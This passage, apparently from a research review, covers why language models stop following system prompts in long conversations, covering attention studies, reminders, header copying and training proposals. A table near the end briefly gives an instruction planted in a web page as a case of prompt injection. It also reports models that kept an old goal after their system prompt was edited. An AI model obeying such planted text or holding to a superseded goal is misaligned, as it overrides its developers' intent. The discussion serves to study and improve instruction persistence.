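Several of these explanations can be true at once. For instance, a model's default behavior explains what it does after it stops following its instructions, but not why it stops.

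### Two chatbots talking for eight rounds

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was the first careful study of the problem. In it, two copies of the same chatbot talked to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user and the other was the agent under test. In one example, the agent's prompt was "Always reply in French", while the user copy's prompt told it to be very happy and respond with joy. The user copy opened with a stock question, such as one about celebrity culture, and the conversation ran for eight rounds of one message each.

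The researchers tested the agent at a given round by replacing the user's message in that round with a fixed probe question ("What do you do in London as a tourist?"). A short program scored the agent's answer from 0 to 1. For the French rule, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. The benchmark has 100 system prompts covering multiple-choice answers, characters, answer formats, facts to remember and languages. Some probes tempt the model to break its rule, such as one that asks the joyful chatbot for its most disappointing experience.

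Across 200 random pairs of prompts, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 followed its system prompt less and less over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-3.5 declined less, but its adherence still fell by 10%.

Li and colleagues also found that the agent gradually began to obey the other speaker's instruction, even though it had seen only the messages written under that system prompt and never the prompt itself. Competition predicts this, and so does a tendency to copy whatever style dominates the recent text. Dilution does not, because a shrinking share of attention could make the agent less French but would not make it more joyful.

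The other speaker's instruction can't be the whole cause, though, because the agent also drifted when the user copy had no system prompt. The set-up probably makes adoption look stronger than it would be with human users, who rarely keep up one manner for eight messages in a row.

### Attention to the system prompt falls in steps

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues measured the system prompt's attention share, which is the sum of the attention weights that the current token gives to the prompt's tokens:

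π(t) = α(t, 1) + α(t, 2) + … + α(t, P)

If the token at position t spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, a system prompt of P tokens would receive a share of P/t. A 100-token prompt would receive 25% of the attention at position 400, and its share would fall gradually to 14% as the model wrote a 300-token reply.

The measured share of attention, however, stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply after each new user message. The user's message therefore mattered more than the number of tokens, which contradicts simple dilution. But the evidence is thin, because the published curves come from one attention head of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 over 12 conversations, and Li and colleagues report only a "co-occurrence" of drift and falling attention.

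Li and colleagues explain the steps geometrically. A model represents each token as a vector, and attention produces new vectors by adding up old ones with positive weights. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains every positively weighted sum of its members. They prove that, in a simplified transformer, if the system prompt's tokens lie in a narrow cone and the model's weights never push a vector out of it, then everything the model generates stays in or near the cone. The model's own reply therefore adds no new directions, which would explain the plateau. A user's message can add directions from outside the cone and widen it, which would explain the drop.

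They also estimate how quickly the prompt's cone becomes a small part of the whole. If the user's text raises the number of dimensions from d₁ to d₂, the prompt's share of the cone's volume is at most on the order of ε^(d₂ − d₁), where ε is a small tolerance. If ε is 0.1, three new dimensions would shrink the share about a thousandfold.

This account is more an illustration than a test. The simplified transformer leaves out the feed-forward layers and normalisation, and the volume of a cone is not the same as attention. One proof guarantees that random user tokens will widen the cone to fill the whole space, but for the largest Llama 2 this guarantee applies only after more than 32,000 tokens, and the model's context window holds 4,096.

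### Split-softmax and what it shows about the cause

If drift comes from falling attention, forcing the model to attend more to the system prompt should reduce it. Split-softmax, the method that Li and colleagues propose, replaces the prompt's share at every attention step with a larger one:

π′(t) = π(t)ᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1

When k is 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the weights of all other tokens shrink in proportion. The method needs no training.

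The researchers compared split-softmax with two alternatives. One repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods damage other abilities if applied too strongly, so the researchers compared them at settings that lowered scores on a standard knowledge test by the same amount. Split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as either alternative. The experiment used only five system prompts, in 20 ordered pairs.

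The result shows that attention to the prompt affects compliance, but not that falling attention caused the drift. Extra attention could also compensate for a problem with a different cause.

The timing of the benefit also fits poorly with the attention explanation. Split-softmax did better than repetition in early turns and worse in later ones. If falling attention were the whole problem, its advantage should have been greatest late in the conversation, because it gives the biggest relative boost when the prompt's share of attention is smallest. With k at 0.5, a share of 25% doubles, but a share of 4% grows fivefold. Repetition may have gained late because copies of the prompt accumulate, so this result is only a hint that something besides attention mattered.

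A later experiment by Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, separates the two ideas better. Xiang gave small Qwen2.5 chat models a system prompt to answer only in French and increased their attention to it in two ways. One boost grew with the length of the text to offset dilution, and the other stayed constant at the same average strength. Without a boost, the 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed in French throughout 78% of eight-turn conversations. At the two strengths tested, this figure was 84% and 91% with the growing boost, and 84% and 88% with the constant one. With 32 conversations per condition, these differences could be due to chance. Still, the growing boost had no clear advantage over the constant one, so the models may have been giving the instruction too little weight from the start.

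Extra attention also had a drawback. When the model had to keep writing to a fixed length, the share of outputs that began to discuss the instruction itself rose from 19% to more than half.

### Trained models lose the prompt faster than untrained ones

Xiang also measured dilution inside the model by giving it two different prompts, each followed by exactly the same text, and comparing its internal states as that text went on. Any difference between the states must come from the prompts. This difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the distance from the prompt and a larger α means faster forgetting.

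In the last layer measured of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, α was 0.36 before training and 0.66 after. When the distance grows 64-fold, about 22% of the difference remains in the untrained model and 6% in the trained one. Most of the increase in α came very early in training, between roughly 0.3 and 1 billion tokens, before attention sinks had formed.

Xiang also separated the prompt's direct influence on a later token from relay, the influence that passes through the tokens in between. In the untrained model, relay carried most of the surviving difference beyond the first layer and hardly faded. Training made relay fade too. When Xiang raised attention to the prompt just enough to cancel dilution, α in the trained model's last layer fell from 0.65 to 0.25. Raising attention equally to a stretch of text after the prompt lowered α only to 0.53. Dilution therefore contributes to the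 prompt's loss of influence, at least in these models.

The comparison is also the best evidence here that pretraining makes the opening text lose influence over a model. But Xiang compared trained models with untrained ones, so any property of ordinary text could be responsible. In the main experiments, the prompt was about a sentence long and was followed by an unrelated encyclopaedia passage, so a good predictor should discount the prompt. A small preliminary run with text that the model had written from the prompt gave similar rates, which suggests that irrelevance doesn't fully explain the loss. The models also hadn't been trained on conversations, and such training could change the rate.

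Xiang found that attention weights are a poor guide to how much of the prompt survives, partly because of attention sinks. This is a reason for caution about the attention share that Li and colleagues measured.

### Neutral text costs little and rival text costs a lot

If dilution weakens instructions, any added text should weaken them. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu tested this in November 2026 by holding length fixed and changing only the content. Each context contained one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end. The rest of the context was either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or statements of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code.

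With neutral filler, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 96% to 100% at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements in the same positions, it scored 11% to 21% at lengths from 8,000 tokens up. The formula for attention explains how both results are possible. If s* is the attention score of the right statement and sⱼ are the scores of everything else, its weight is:

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ))

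If the right statement has an attention score of 10, it keeps 96% of the attention when the context also contains a thousand irrelevant tokens that score 0. Adding one rival that also scores 10 cuts its share to 49%. Across more than 126,000 of Liu's trials on five models, the attention left on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly the model did, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not change the attention directly, so this is a correlation.

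These figures overstate how much competition would weaken a system prompt. Nothing in the text marks one code as the true one, and the longest contexts contained about 50 rival codes on average, so no method could have reliably picked the intended one. A system prompt has its own markers, and the model is trained to respect them. Still, a single rival did more damage than an even split would. A model that gave two codes equal probability would lose 0.69 on Liu's scale, but Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 1.37 on average at 2,048 tokens. Statements about things other than the river had little effect. By analogy, a long conversation about recipes should do little to weaken a rule to reply in French, but each message in English should weaken it slightly.

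Liu also casts doubt on some of the evidence that length alone does harm. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* includes tests in which the filler was hidden from the model but still counted towards the distance. When Liu also hid the filler this way, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 points, although the same filler did not reduce accuracy when the model could see it. Hiding filler leaves gaps between positions that do not occur in training, and those gaps may have caused the drop. Liu's results apply to looking up a fact, and all the models in the retrieval tests had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

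### Copying an earlier record

If drift comes from imitation, what the earlier replies say should matter more than how many there are. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift* with a simulated stock trader instructed in its system prompt to maximise profit and pressed by messages in the conversation to cut emissions instead. Of the models tested, only the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, drifted over 30 steps. The researchers then gave the other models GPT-4o-mini's 30 steps as their own history and let them continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted before, moved further from the goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to it.

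Both histories were 30 steps long, so dilution can't easily explain the difference. Imitation can, but so might the portfolio the models inherited along with the pattern of behaviour. In a related test, several models put new money into the right shares but were counted as drifting because they didn't sell the wrong ones.

Another of their experiments tests whether a model follows the current system prompt or continues its own earlier behavior. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, as instructed. The researchers then edited the system prompt at the start of the context so that it asked for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, so the 15 earlier steps influenced them more than the edited system prompt did.

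Compliance fell steeply in the tests by Canaverde and colleagues but not in *ComplexIF*. Imitation could also help explain this difference, because the earlier replies in *ComplexIF* came from stronger models, but the conversations also differed in length.

Imitation can preserve an instruction as well as erode it. Xiang let small models write freely from pairs of prompts, then tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the later text which prompt a model had started with. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect differences in details, wording or genre. It could still tell the language in more than 80% of cases, even though the prompt's trace inside the model had faded about as fast for language as for a single changed word. Each French sentence presumably made the next one more likely to be French. When the Qwen model switched languages, it mostly switched to Chinese,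 which Xiang describes as its dominant mode.

### Falling back on a default

That switch to Chinese is consistent with a return to a default, and so is the fading of the fictional characters that models played in a study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues. Playing a character generally made the models worse at following other instructions. When the models were interviewed in character, their scores gradually approached those they had without a character. In conversations about ordinary tasks, scores rose at first and then fell. The researchers suggest that changes of subject distracted the models, an explanation closer to competition.

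If a model drifts toward a default behavior, the drift should also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports this leveling off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, but a later study of simulated students found none within 28 turns.

### What reminders can and can't tell us

*Did You Forget What I Asked?*, from March 2026, found that a reminder at the end of a prompt restored compliance with formatting instructions. When given one formatting rule, such as writing an essay in capital letters, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B followed it 86% to 89% of the time. Adding five maths problems to the prompt cut that to between 67% and 72%. When the prompt ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above", compliance was 90% to 100% whatever the added task.

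The reminder sentence probably explains little of the improvement. That version also took the rule out of the prompt and put it under a heading in capitals, and it dropped the original essay, so the model had less to do. With one maths problem, the average reply was about half as long. In a separate experiment that used one to five rules and compared prompts with and without the reminder, the reminder raised compliance by only 1.7 to 5.8 points on average, and in one condition compliance fell by 20 points.

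The study shows that a model can break a rule even in a single exchange of a few hundred tokens. Compliance dropped most for rules that applied at the end of a reply, such as a required closing phrase, and barely dropped for bans on commas or certain words. Dilution might contribute to the drop for end-of-reply rules, because the reply adds text between the rule and the point where it applies. But a ban on commas also has to hold until the end of the reply, so dilution may not fully explain the difference.

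In September 2026, Leins, Haase and colleagues compared reminders over longer conversations in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns.

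| Added before some of the student's replies | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to keep to the persona | 22–27% |
| The complete persona description | 35–38% |
| A new instruction about which symptoms to show more or less | 87% |

Repeating the whole description right before a reply did not restore the original behaviour. On average, it only stopped the decline for a few turns. This suggests that distance from the instruction was not the only problem, though the evidence is weakened because the repeated text applied to just one of the two replies in each rated segment. Some of the decline may not be drift at all, because a student who has already described a chaotic morning has less reason to mention it again.

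The 87% figure is weak evidence about the cause. A separate model wrote those instructions with access to how far the student's score on each symptom had moved, and the same symptoms made up the final score. The persona agent was therefore receiving new instructions that targeted the symptoms being tested.

Reminders are generally a poor way to distinguish between the explanations, because every explanation in the first table predicts that they should help. A rule repeated near the end of the context is closer to the response, has less competing text after it, and no longer depends on the opening.

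### What a pretraining cause could explain

Most failures in StateTrack-Bench came from models that could still state the rule. Leins and colleagues cite similar findings for personas, which models describe consistently when asked but fail to maintain in free conversation. In both cases, the model still has access to its instructions. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of actual loss of access. Its system retrieves only the relevant parts of a conversation and keeps lasting instructions in a separate block. Removing that block lowered the score for following instructions from 8.18 to 1.95, presumably because retrieval by topic often left the instruction out.

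Accurate recall of the instructions isn't evidence against the explanation that a model has learned to give little weight to the start of its context, because such a model could also recite its rules while breaking them. Accurate recall is also consistent with the competition and imitation explanations.

The stepwise fall in attention is the finding that best fits a pretraining cause. A model pretrained on packed text without a document mask may have learned to pay less attention to whatever precedes a sudden change of voice or subject, and a user's message is such a change. Its attention to the system prompt would then hold steady during its own replies and drop after each user message. The cone account predicts the same pattern, but comparing models pretrained with and without a document mask could help separate the two explanations. If packing is responsible, the drops should be smaller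 in the model pretrained with the mask.

Truncation may also partly cause imitation. In the bit process from Ding and colleagues, a model trained without the first bit treats it as one piece of evidence among many, much as Qwen3-235B seemed to treat its edited system prompt. But whole documents also teach imitation, because most keep to one language, format and style.

Li and colleagues argue that models lose track of instructions because they learn from continuous text and single exchanges and then have to cope with long conversations, but they did not test this. They did find that the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave its system prompt more attention than the base version, so later training can increase attention to opening text. The system prompt's share of attention still fell from turn to turn. *DIAL* (2026) suggests that longer training examples alone may have limited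 effect. The researchers fine-tuned a model to follow a style specified in a line of text, and put earlier conversation turns before half the training requests. When that line appeared only in the first turn, the model still lost the style from turn 2 onward.

Pretraining alone doesn't determine whether a model keeps following its system prompt. In Menon and colleagues' experiment with the edited system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the old goal when it answered directly but reliably adopted the new one when allowed to reason first.

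## Changes to the data pipeline that could make instructions last

If training text teaches models how much weight to give a text's opening, developers could change that training text so that openings matter more. Researchers have tried several such changes since 2019, mostly to speed up learning or to control style. The table lists them alongside two untested proposals.

| Change | Premise it addresses | Status |
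|---|---|---|
| Copy a document's header onto its later pieces | 1: cuts remove openings that later text needs | Tested with short labels, proposed for instructions |
| Start each document with a preamble that describes it | 2: models learn to give openings less weight | Tested for learning speed and steering |
| Write long documents whose endings depend on an opening rule | 2, at long distances | Proposed |
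| Fine-tune on conversations with standing instructions | 3: the habit survives later training | Tested for recall and general chat quality |
| Add distractions and explicit revocations to those conversations | 3 | Proposed |
| Reward late replies that resemble good single-turn replies | 3 | Tested on problems revealed in steps, proposed for system prompts |

### Copying the header onto later pieces

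When software has to cut a long document, it can copy the opening to the start of each later piece. For example, cutting the 1,200-token weather record after 1,000 tokens leaves the fifth exchange without its system prompt. Copying the 200-token prompt in front of that exchange makes a 400-token piece.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) did this in *CTRL* with one-token labels called control codes. They cut their training text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and began every sequence with a code for its source, even if the sequence started partway through a document. The code clearly affected what the finished model wrote. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a spider and a scream under the horror code, and a product review with a rating of 4.0 under the reviews code.

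*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used longer headers, such as a web address or a quality score, with sequences of 4,096 tokens. If a document filled several sequences, each one got the header. Both projects copied headers as part of a larger method, so their results don't isolate the effect of copying.

Copying a short label adds very few tokens, but a system prompt can be long. Copying makes the weather record 17% longer, and a 2,000-token system prompt would take up about a quarter of every later 8,192-token sequence.

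Copying also removes the distance between an instruction and the text it governs. In the original record, the fifth exchange comes 800 tokens after the end of the system prompt, but in the new piece it immediately follows the prompt. The model practices following the rule, but not following it late in a conversation.

The copied header can also be out of date. If the developer switches the weather tool to Celsius in the third exchange, a later piece with the original system prompt would show the assistant breaking its Fahrenheit rule, which is worse than showing no rule. The software would need to copy the rules in force at the cut. By contrast, the overlapping pieces that Yin and colleagues tested repeat the text just before the cut but can leave out the opening.

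### Preambles that govern the document

A preamble gives the model a reason to use the opening if it reliably helps to predict the rest of the document. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain this with a model that has to work out whether it is reading Wikipedia or Reddit. Without a label, it averages over the possible sources f:

P(next token | text) = Σ_f P(next token | text, f) · P(f | text)

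Suppose a slang word has a probability of 5% on Reddit and 0.1% on Wikipedia. If a few casual sentences lead the model to assign a 90% probability to Reddit as the source and 10% to Wikipedia, it gives the word a probability of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or about 4.5%. With a reliable label for Wikipedia, the probability is 0.1%, because the casual sentences no longer affect the model's estimate of the source. They can still affect the prediction in other ways, since the model also conditions on the text itself.

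This is the bit process from Ding and colleagues with the first bit always present and marked. A system prompt should work like the label, so that a few replies in the wrong style don't lead the model to infer that a different style applies.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a scoring model to rate the training text and put a "good" or "bad" token before each rated segment. At generation time they supplied the "good" token. This satisfied human preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, which suggests that control learned early can be stronger than control added later. But as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains, the token came before individual sentences or lines, so its influence never had to last over a long stretch of text.

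Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training, then used ordinary text for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten tests after 160 billion tokens. With ordinary training, the model averaged 55.7% after the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

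Their steering test is closer to the system prompt question. They invented a suitable website name for each of the ten tests and put it before the questions. This raised the average score by 0.5 points for the model trained with website names and by 0.1 for the ordinary model. On a separate common-sense test, the model trained with website names scored 60.9% under the name of a trivia site and 53.6% under that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The opening line still affected this model's answers after 16 billion tokens of training without such lines, which mildly supports premise 3. However, Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, so the 0.4-point difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

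The faster learning is weaker evidence. When Gao and colleagues replaced each website name with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. The model benefited from knowing which documents belonged together, even when the header was meaningless. A system prompt is usually new text, so the model has to understand it.

Headers that speed up learning may also differ from those that control output best. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while topic labels and quality scores gave no speed-up. But Fan and colleagues note that topic and format labels gave stronger control over the output in that study. In their own experiments, more detailed quality scores gave a speed-up similar to that from web addresses.

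A model can come to depend on preambles. When Gao and colleagues used website names throughout training, the average score without them fell to 50.3%, well below that of a model trained ordinarily. A final stage of ordinary text prevented this. Fan and colleagues instead left out the header 10% of the time and tested their models with an empty pair of markers in its place. Such markers could signal that the header is missing, so the model need not learn to rely less on headers in general.

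At least one large developer now uses the technique. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes starting each pretraining example with a readable line that gives the example's type, language, subject area and source. At first the model learns to predict this line as well as the text. Later the developers exclude the line from the loss but keep it in the model's input, much as fine-tuning usually treats a system prompt.

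### A separate channel for control

Castillo and colleagues went further in November 2026 by keeping the preamble out of the text altogether. Their models receive descriptive labels through a separate encoder. The part of the model that generates text can attend to the encoder's output, but the text cannot change that output. The labels describe what the next stretch of about 256 tokens contains, and they come from features that a sparse autoencoder found inside another language model.

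The researchers also deliberately joined pieces of unrelated documents, which made the earlier text a poor predictor of what came next and the labels more useful. With a separate channel, which ordinary packing lacks, the model can learn to rely less on the text and more on the instructions.

Castillo and colleagues compared a 412-million-parameter model that had the separate channel with an ordinary 399-million-parameter model trained on the same data with the same recipe. The model with the channel was easier to steer towards a chosen concept, and more of the steering survived when someone added text designed to undo it. The advantage was less clear at 3 billion parameters. An ordinary model fine-tuned to follow steering instructions in its prompt expressed the concepts more strongly when nobody was attacking it, though they say this comparison favoured the ordinary model.

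These tests scored single replies. Every stretch of text also gets fresh labels, so the control signal is always nearby. Labeling text this often would be a practical way to keep a system prompt in effect, but it doesn't show that a model can follow an instruction it read 50,000 tokens ago.

Labelling takes a lot of computation. It used 5% to 10% of the computing budget for the larger model, which went through its data nearly ten times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling a dataset used only once would need about half as much computation as pretraining.

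### Long documents whose endings depend on an opening rule

The preambles in these experiments are fairly close to the text they govern. Developers could train models to follow instructions over longer distances by generating documents whose endings depend on a rule stated only at the start.

Suppose the minutes of a meeting run to 32,000 tokens. The first line requires a two-thirds majority to pass a motion. At the end, 60 people vote for a motion and 40 against, so it fails. A second document is identical up to the result, except that its first line requires only a simple majority, so the motion passes. A model that doesn't use the first line can only guess the result.

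To produce such a pair, a developer would:

1. choose two rules that lead to different outcomes;
2. write a middle section that fits both rules and doesn't reveal which one applies, for example by making every earlier vote 90 to 10;
3. let a program work out the correct ending under each rule;
4. vary the distance between the rule and the decision.

The third step matters because the model that writes the minutes may itself lose track of the rule.

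The training signal would be weak without further changes. A model that guesses between two equally likely outcomes has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on the deciding token. If the document has 20 such decisions, ignoring the rule adds about 14 to the total loss. If the other tokens have an average loss of 2, the whole document has a loss of about 64,000, and that 14 is roughly 0.02% of it. Developers could give the deciding tokens more weight, much as Zhu and colleagues did for tokens with a lot of text before them.

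Generating enough text looks feasible. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes turning web documents into about 300 billion tokens of instructions and answers for pretraining. One percent of a 6-trillion-token pretraining run would be 60 billion tokens, enough for nearly 2 million sets of minutes. The *FineInstructions* pairs wouldn't serve the same purpose, because about three fit in the length of one source document and each answer comes soon after its instruction.

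The main risk is that the model learns to follow rules only in the kinds of documents it trained on. It might check the first line of meeting minutes for a voting rule and still drift from a system prompt, so the training documents would need many kinds of rules and formats. Megadocs are somewhat encouraging because they show that a model can benefit from connecting distant parts of an artificial document, but the benefit was better text prediction.

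### Ghost Attention, a 2023 attempt

Meta's developers found that early versions of their Llama 2 chat models forgot an instruction after a few turns. *Llama 2* (2023) describes their remedy, Ghost Attention, which trains a model to answer as if someone had just reminded it of the instruction:

1. Take an existing conversation and add an instruction, such as "Act as Napoleon", to every user message.
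2. Let the current model write replies to these messages.
3. Delete the instruction from every user message except the first.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result, but compute the loss only on the final reply.

The fourth step deals with earlier assistant messages that may not match the instruction. If those messages break the rule and the final reply follows it, the model could also get practice at returning to a rule after a lapse. The bit process predicts that missing openings do the most harm to this kind of recovery.

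The results looked perfect. Human evaluators told the model about a hobby or persona in the first message and asked about it later.

| Turn | Without Ghost Attention | With Ghost Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

But questions such as "What is your favorite hobby?" test recall, so a model could answer them correctly and still stop acting like Napoleon. The conversations also stayed under about 4,000 tokens, and the test used the same kinds of instructions as the training. The evidence for other rules is a few examples, including one in which the model kept answering in haiku.

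Meta applied Ghost Attention after the third round of reinforcement learning, so the released chat models presumably had it. The method may have helped, but Li and colleagues found in 2024 that the largest of these models still followed its system prompt less and less over eight rounds of conversation.

The method requires few resources because it reuses existing conversations and the model generates its own training data. The model could wrongly learn that the first instruction always applies, so the developers suggested adding conversations in which the system message changes partway through.

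### Standing instructions, distractions and revocations

Later developers used a wider range of instructions. *Command A* (2025) describes adding artificial system prompts to the requests used in fine-tuning and preference training. These prompts set a language, require a format such as JSON or ban particular words, and the developers tried to make them as varied as possible.

Targeted fine-tuning helps models follow system prompts, at least in short tests. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), a fine-tuning mix aimed at system messages improved scores significantly. The paper also compares placing the same instructions in the system message and at the start of the user message. Most of the leading models tested did worse when the instructions were in the system message, although the instructions' position in the text barely changed. Position can therefore explain little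 of the gap, and the likelier cause is what the models had learned about the markers around a system message.

The quality of the example conversations matters too. For *ConsistentChat*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) generated about 15,000 conversations by writing all the user's questions first and then all the replies in one pass, so that early replies could take later questions into account. Across three base models, training on these conversations gave average consistency ratings 3% to 5% higher than training on the best existing dataset and 20% to 26% higher than training on the weakest. Other language models gave these ratings, which measured whether a conversation was coherent, not whether it obeyed a rule.

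A dataset meant to teach persistence would put the rule in the system prompt and make late replies depend on it. It would also need distractions that suggest different behaviour, since Liu found that competing text does far more damage than neutral filler. For example, if the system prompt requires French, the user should write in English, quote English articles and change the subject. Some conversations should include an earlier reply mistakenly written in English, so the model learns to return to French. Others should include a legitimate instruction to stop using French.

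### What 10,000 extra conversations did in TurnWise

*TurnWise*, from March 2026, measures how multi-turn training data affects the smaller Olmo 3 model, a recent open model. The researchers took single requests from real chats, had GPT-4.1 write related requests to precede them, and added the resulting conversations, with two to eight user turns each, to the model's training data.

The multi-turn score in the table is the length-adjusted percentage of replies that a judge preferred to GPT-4's reply to the same request asked on its own. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit, in a single turn. MMLU is a standard knowledge test.

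| Training | Multi-turn score | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before the addition | 10.0 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Fine-tuning with 10,000 conversations | 24.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Preference training without multi-turn data | 37.4 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference training with 10,000 conversations | 39.1 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| Preference training with 20,000 mixed conversations | 43.4 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

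(In the mixed set, some of the conversations came from a model that played both the user and the assistant.)

Fine-tuning more than doubled the multi-turn score but made the model worse at following instructions and at answering knowledge questions. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model picked up weaknesses from the models that wrote the replies. Preference training, which only needs one answer to be better than another, raised the multi-turn score by less but had little effect on instruction following or knowledge. The researchers recommend either preference training or using stronger models to write the data.

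These gains are weak evidence that instructions last. Every request in the test makes sense without the earlier ones, and so does the final request in each of the GPT-4.1 conversations, because it was originally a standalone request. A model can therefore produce a good final reply without using the start of the conversation. Training on many such examples could even teach it that it can ignore early turns. The 4.6-point drop on IFEval shows that a model can improve at conversation while getting worse at following instructions.

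### Reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors

Models often solve a problem when they get all the information at once but fail when it arrives over several turns. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace 70% to 90% of these failures to the model's own earlier replies, which it keeps building on even after the user corrects them. GPT-4o assigned the causes, so the percentages depend on its judgement.

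Their training method uses the model's single-turn ability as a guide, or anchor. They merge everything the user has said into one complete request, and keep only cases where the model does better with this request than with the conversation. During reinforcement learning, each final reply m gets two rewards:

R = R_v + αR_s

R_v is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. R_s is high if the original model would have been likely to write the same reply to the merged request. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the reply's tokens:

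R_s = (∏ₜ P(mₜ | merged request, m₁, …, mₜ₋₁))^(1/|m|)

The factor α is small enough that a correct answer still counts for more than a familiar one.

The researchers trained four small models on school maths problems. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 85.7% when the user added information step by step, and from 66.9% to 82.2% when the user corrected earlier mistakes. On programming problems, which weren't part of the training, it rose from 31.2% to 35.0%. Across the four models, ordinary reinforcement learning with only the first reward and no anchor achieved 60% to 88% of the average gain.

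To adapt this to system prompts, a developer could build the anchor from the system prompt and the latest request, leaving out the conversation between them. The reward would then be higher for late replies that resemble what the model would have written at turn 1. This targets both imitation of earlier lapses and competition from the user's messages. It is untested and would require scoring every reply twice.

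It could also make the model ignore earlier information it should use. If the user mentions a nut allergy at turn 5 and asks for a recipe at turn 30, the reply should take the allergy into account, but the anchor wouldn't contain that information. Chen and colleagues avoid this by including everything the user said in the merged request. A long conversation would need a summary of the facts and rules still in force, and any mistake in the summary would become part of the reward.

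### When a model persists too much

A model that never drops an instruction is also faulty. If the system prompt says "Reply in French", the right language at turn 20 depends on what has happened since and who had the authority to change the rule.

| What happens at turn 20 | Language of the reply |
|---|---|
| The user asks about something else in English | French |
| The user asks for English, and the developer meant the rule to be firm | French |
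| The user asks for English, and the developer meant French only as a default | English |
| The developer sends a new instruction to use English | English |
| A web page that the model reads contains the words "reply in English" | French |

A model that always keeps the first rule gets two of the five cases wrong, because it ignores both legitimate changes to English. A model that follows the latest instruction from any source also gets two wrong, because it drops a firm rule at the user's request and obeys the web page. Both models would score three out of five despite having opposite faults, so a test should report each case separately.

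In some situations, models already keep following old instructions for too long. In the experiment by Menon and colleagues, Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit after the researchers edited its system prompt to ask for low emissions. Training on instructions that never change could make this worse. If only one training conversation in 100 contained a legitimate change, a model that ignored all changes would still behave correctly in the other 99.

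Developers could counter this with sets of conversations that are identical up to turn 20 and then continue in each of the five ways, so the model would have to use the source of the new instruction. Developers would also need to state in the system prompt which rules are firm and which are defaults, because training can't recover an intention they never expressed.

### A direct test of the hypothesis

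No published study appears to have varied how pretraining sequences are built and then measured whether the model kept following its system prompt over many turns. Ding and colleagues varied the sequences but tested base models on short tasks. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned their models after pretraining but tested them on classification.

A direct test would cross the two main choices, cuts and masks:

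| | Plain causal mask | Document mask |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenate-then-split | Cuts and unrelated text | Cuts only |
| Best-fit packing | Unrelated text only | Neither |

Even best-fit packing cuts documents longer than the context window. Ding and colleagues trained models at 2,048 tokens with three combinations of packing method and attention mask, but they didn't train one with best-fit packing and a plain causal mask. Without that combination, we can't tell whether the harm from cutting documents depends on the mask.

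The models should be the same size and train on the same documents, with the same boundary markers and number of tokens. Training each combination three times, with a different random seed each time, would roughly show how much models differ by chance. Gao and colleagues report that pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so twelve similar runs would take about 18,000.

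All twelve models would then go through the same long-context stage and the same fine-tuning on whole conversations. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a suitable method, which packs complete conversations into sequences of 65,536 tokens and skips any that are too long. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* also describes dropping conversations that don't fit instead of cutting them. Testing the models at several points during fine-tuning would show how quickly any difference between them disappears.

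The tests should change one thing at a time:

- **Distance:** put between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens of neutral text between the system prompt and a single request.
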